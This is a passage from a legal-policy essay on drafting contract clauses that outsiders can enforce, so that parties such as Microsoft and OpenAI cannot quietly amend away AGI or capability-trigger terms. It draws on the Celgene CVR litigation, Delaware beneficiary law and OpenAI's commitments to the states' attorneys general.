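Some prominent legal scholars think courts should enforce a ban on amendments if the parties agreed to one, because people sometimes benefit from limiting their own future choices. Kevin Davis disputes the premises of that argument in *The Demand for Immutable Contracts* and notes that courts appear reluctant to enforce such bans. A drafter should assume that two willing parties can always amend the contract.

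### Whom the clause protects

For most clauses this does little harm. If Amazon and OpenAI had deleted the milestone from their letter, the change would have affected almost no one except the two companies and their shareholders, who could judge for themselves whether it was worth making.

A clause meant to protect outsiders fails its purpose if the parties are free to amend it. In the licence example, the companies gain 40 by continuing a licence that costs outsiders 50, so they will drop the clause just when outsiders need it.

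The AGI clause gave OpenAI bargaining power and, with the caps on investors' returns, reserved part of the gains from AGI for OpenAI's mission. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, calls the loss of the caps "enormous" but describes the restructuring as an improvement on OpenAI's earlier proposal in other ways.

Drafters can tell which kind of clause they have by asking who would object if both signatories deleted it. If nobody would, they can leave the clause open to amendment and skip the measures described below.

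### Trustees, votes and the Celgene case

Contingent value rights (CVRs) routinely give outsiders a say. A public company has too many former shareholders for them all to sign a contract, so the buyer usually makes the agreement with a rights agent who represents them (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Key Components and Trends of CVRs in Life Sciences Public M&A Deals*, 2023). *The Rise Of Contingent Value* (Brown, 2026) reports that 27 public deals used CVRs in 2025, up from seven in 2024.

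Bristol Myers Squibb's purchase of Celgene, another drug company, shows how this protection can fail. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, describes the facts in *UMB Bank v. Bristol-Myers* (2026). In 2019 Celgene's shareholders received a Bristol Myers share, $50 in cash and one contingent value right (CVR) for each share they owned. Each CVR would pay $9 if US regulators approved three Celgene drugs by set dates, and nothing if any approval was late. Bristol Myers and the trustee representing the CVR holders could amend the agreement without the holders' consent only if the change did not hurt them. Any other amendment needed majority consent from the holders.

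The holders lost their payout without any amendment to the contract. Bristol Myers met the first deadline but missed the second, on 31 December 2020. The FDA approved the late drug, Breyanzi, on 5 February 2021, according to Claims Journal's *Bristol Myers Beats $6.4 Billion Lawsuit Over Delayed Cancer Drug* (2024). Holders accused the company of slowly sending information to the FDA and slowly preparing its factories for inspection to avoid paying $6.4 billion.

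The agreement required "Diligent Efforts" to win the approvals, but only the trustee could sue over a breach. Three weeks before the deadline, one of the largest investors warned that the trustee, Equiniti, was affiliated with Bristol Myers. Investors who owned more than half of the CVRs replaced Equiniti in writing with UMB Bank. Bristol Myers announced the change, and UMB sued in June 2021.

Nearly two and a half years into the case, Bristol Myers argued that UMB had never become the trustee. Under the agreement, only registered holders could replace a trustee, and a clearing house was the registered holder of almost every CVR, on behalf of the investors. The investors had signed the document themselves instead of telling the clearing house to sign. The trial judge accepted the argument and dismissed the case in September 2024.

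UMB filed a second suit, and Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers to Face $6.7 Billion Celgene Deal Payout Suit* (2025) reports that the judge let at least one of its claims proceed. In August 2026 the appeals court revived the original case, finding that Bristol Myers had waived its objection by accepting UMB while knowing who had signed. The appeals judges considered it critical that this waiver did not harm the investors the agreement was meant to protect. By then, more than five and a half years after the missed deadline, the courts had not yet decided whether Bristol Myers had tried hard enough.

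Investors who sued without the trustee did worse. In May 2026 the trial judge ruled that a former Celgene shareholder could not enforce the agreement himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers Shuts Down Lawsuit Over Celgene Investor Rights* (2026). A drafter who relies on a single guardian should therefore choose one with no ties to either company, pay for its lawyers in advance, and state whose signatures are enough to replace it. The contract should also let somebody else sue if the guardian does not.

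Majority votes have a different weakness, clearest in corporate lending. Willkie's *Exit Consents in a Liability Management World* (2026) describes deals in which a majority of lenders reduces the value of the minority's loans without its consent. It quotes an analysis of seven deals from 2022 to 2024 in which the excluded lenders lost everything they could have expected to recover. Even lenders who joined but were not in the group driving the deal lost between 18% and 64% of their earlier value.

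A vote would also be a poor way to protect the public from a change in an AI contract, because CVR holders want money and would sensibly vote for any change that paid them enough. A clause meant to keep a powerful model out of one company's hands needs a guardian that cannot accept payment for agreeing to change it.

### Giving an outsider a right of its own

The two companies can give a named outsider, such as a charity, a right to enforce the clause. The Delaware Court of Chancery set out the test for such rights in *Luigi Crispo v. Elon R. Musk*, a Twitter shareholder's suit over Musk's agreement to buy the company. An outsider can enforce a contract if the parties intended it to benefit the outsider, the benefit is a gift or settles an obligation they already owed the outsider, and that intention was a material part of their purpose in making the contract.

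The parties can also decide when the outsider's right vests. Once it vests, they need the outsider's consent to change or cancel it. This is the main exception to Cardozo's rule, and a drafter can use it by stating that the right vests on signing.

Most commercial contracts bar outsiders from enforcing them, as the Amazon letter did. Delaware courts give such terms real weight, so a drafter who copies one has to write an exception for the charity. An investor's licence is also an unlikely place to protect the public, and a judge may doubt that doing so was a material part of its purpose, so the contract should explain why the clause is there.

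Having the charity sign the contract avoids most of this doubt. The other two parties then need its agreement to undo the contract, unless the contract provides otherwise.

### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring already gave a nonprofit and two states a role in later changes. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". Before agreeing not to object to the restructuring, Delaware obtained commitments that the nonprofit would appoint the new company's directors and could remove them, and that the nonprofit's safety committee would keep the power to stop a model's release.

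California's terms are more detailed. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the nonprofit's written approval for six kinds of decision, including a change to the company's mission or a sale of its material assets. The nonprofit must also give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to any of four things:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to its mission
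- a material cut in the rights of the nonprofit's special shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The Microsoft contract appears on neither list. Under the memorandum, OpenAI would have had to warn California before moving its head office to Texas, but it did not have to give a warning before it gave up the AGI clause six months later. The attorneys general may have thought of the clause as an ordinary commercial term, or may not have expected the companies to remove it so soon.

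Even for the listed changes, California gets notice but no veto, so to stop one it would have to persuade the nonprofit or go to court. But it can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, and a notice that leaves out material facts does not start the 21-day period. A partnership contract could easily include both terms.

The nonprofit might not use its powers. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control "is illusory", because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the company. The commitments require only two of the nonprofit's directors to stay off the company's board, so most of the directors protecting a clause could also sit on the board of the company that may want to remove it. The nonprofit also owns part of the company and will get more shares if the company does very well, which gives it a financial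 reason to approve whatever helps the company grow.

Two smaller terms are better models. The company must give the nonprofit research access and staff support under an agreement that cannot end without the nonprofit's written consent. If the contract that gives the safety committee its approval power is materially amended, the company must also send the amendment to California. Similar terms for the AGI clause would have given the nonprofit a veto and required the company to send the state any material changes.

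The memorandum ends only if OpenAI and California both agree in writing, so whether it lasts depends on future attorneys general. The campaign group Not For Private Gain quotes promises from both current attorneys general to keep watch, but their successors may have other priorities.

### Publication and law

Publishing the clause doesn't stop the parties from changing it, but it makes changes harder to hide. If Microsoft and OpenAI had published each version of the AGI clause, employees, customers and officials could have seen what they were losing with each change. That might not have saved the clause, since the companies publicly announced its end and no public authority is known to have objected.

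A statute can limit what the parties may agree to. The US Trust Indenture Act, for example, restricts amendments to the contracts between companies and their bondholders. In a case involving Marblegate, an investment firm, a trial judge read the Act as banning any amendment that in practice eliminated a bondholder's right to payment. Kirkland & Ellis' *Second Circuit Vacates Marblegate and Removes Uncertainty Surrounding Out-of-Court Restructurings* (2017) reports that the appeals court rejected that reading. Companies therefore need a bondholder's consent to cancel the right to be paid, but they can sometimes make that right worthless without it.

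Companies can also avoid a law by choosing a form of contract it doesn't cover. Sidley's *2024 Survey of Trends and Key Components of CVRs in Life Sciences* found only one transferable CVR in life-sciences deals announced since 2019, probably Celgene's, which traded on an exchange. Holders cannot sell the other CVRs, so those generally don't count as securities and companies need not register them with the SEC.

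For a danger that affects everyone, a law that regulates the model directly is better than one that protects a contract. A drug company still cannot sell an unapproved drug if its licensor agrees to drop the approval milestone from their contract. Likewise, a law restricting models above a stated level of ability would apply regardless of what a lab and its investor had agreed. Until such a law exists, a contract may be the public's only protection.

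### Planning for changes

Parties who expect to change a clause can agree in advance on review dates, a notice requirement, a price for removing the clause and a replacement term. None of these binds two companies that both want to ignore them, because the parties to a contract can always agree to change it, as Hart and Moore pointed out in 1988. Each measure therefore works only if the companies need an outsider's consent.

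Scheduled reviews let the parties correct the clause's test before either knows whom the correction would help. The Microsoft contract was reopened because of a financing deadline and a cloud dispute, which had little to do with how well the AGI clause was written. Reviews won't prevent such crises, but the contract can make the clause easier to change at a review than at other times.

The price of removing the clause should go to an outsider, such as a foundation. If the investor paid the lab instead, the two companies could cancel the payment along with the clause. Suppose removing the clause would gain the companies 40 and cost outsiders 50. If the companies must pay the foundation 50 to do so, they will keep the clause. If new data centres double their gain to 80, they will pay the 50 and still be 30 better off, and the foundation can use the money to make up the outsiders' loss.

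A flat price for removing the clause is too high in the early years. If there is only an even chance that a model will ever reach the trigger, the outsiders' expected loss from removal is 25. The companies' expected gain is 20, or 35 if new investors would pay 15 more for a lab with settled terms. In that case the companies would gain more than the outsiders lose, but a price of 50 would block removal. The parties could start the price at 25 and raise it by a fixed amount each year, although nobody can estimate an outsider's loss this precisely in a real contract.

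The contract must also define removal broadly. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI kept AGI as a trigger but moved Microsoft's rights to models out of its reach, so a price on "removal" alone would not have fallen due. For the software-engineer clause, the terms might read:

> The Foundation may enforce this clause, and its right to do so vests on signing. The parties will not end, change or waive any part of this clause without the Foundation's written consent, with two exceptions. On 1 March 2028 and 1 March 2030, after 60 days' notice, they may replace the test with one that the panel certifies to be of comparable difficulty. At any time, after 60 days' notice, they may end the clause by paying the Foundation the sum in Schedule D. If they do, all exclusivity ends on 31 December 2030, or immediately if that date has passed.

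The last sentence is the replacement term. It drops the capability test but moves the final end of exclusivity two years earlier, so other customers give up the chance of an even earlier opening for a certain date. The companies could still get around it by ending the clause and signing a new exclusive licence the next day, or the investor could buy the lab. The contract should therefore rule out a new exclusive licence before 2033 and require the Foundation's consent to a change of control. A change of control is also the first item on California's notice list.

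### Objections to rigid terms

A contract is worth less to the parties if it has terms they can't change. In the licence example with a certain trigger, an outsider's veto would leave the lab with 60 instead of 80 and the investor with nothing instead of 20. An investor who foresees this will pay less at signing, which a lab short of cash may not be able to afford. The Chancery opinion in Crispo's case cites the same worry among merger lawyers, who fear that giving shareholders rights would prevent the companies from renegotiating a deal that both still want. The veto costs the two companies 40 in total, so it is worth having only if outsiders would lose more than that without it.

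An outsider with a veto may also hold out for money. If the licence would cost the public only 5, a foundation could still refuse consent until the companies paid it most of the 40 they stood to gain. Charities may be less inclined to do this than hedge funds, but a charity that needs money for good causes has a reason to bargain hard. The price in Schedule D caps what the Foundation can demand for removing the clause, but the parties may set it too low. Limiting the right to one foundation avoids the flood of lawsuits that the Delaware court feared if every shareholder could sue, but it again leaves the clause dependent on a single guardian.

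The most serious objection to limiting changes is that the people who write a capability clause know very little about the models it will govern. For example, a 50% threshold on ARC-AGI-3 would have needed correcting within eight months of the test's launch. A cautious foundation might refuse to correct it, either because it suspected a trick or because an early trigger suited its mission. The draft therefore lets the parties replace a bad test at a review without the Foundation's consent. But reviews are two years apart, which is too long for a fast-moving test, so a clause based on one needs a review every six months or so. At each review, a party that loses at the trigger could also propose a harder test, and the panel would have to judge whether "comparable difficulty" meant comparable for 2026 models or for 2028 models.

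A lab that needs outside money will probably find investors more willing to accept notice and a removal price than an absolute veto. Those terms would have given the nonprofit, the attorneys general and the public 60 days to object before the AGI clause was removed, though they would not have saved it if Microsoft and OpenAI were determined enough to remove it.
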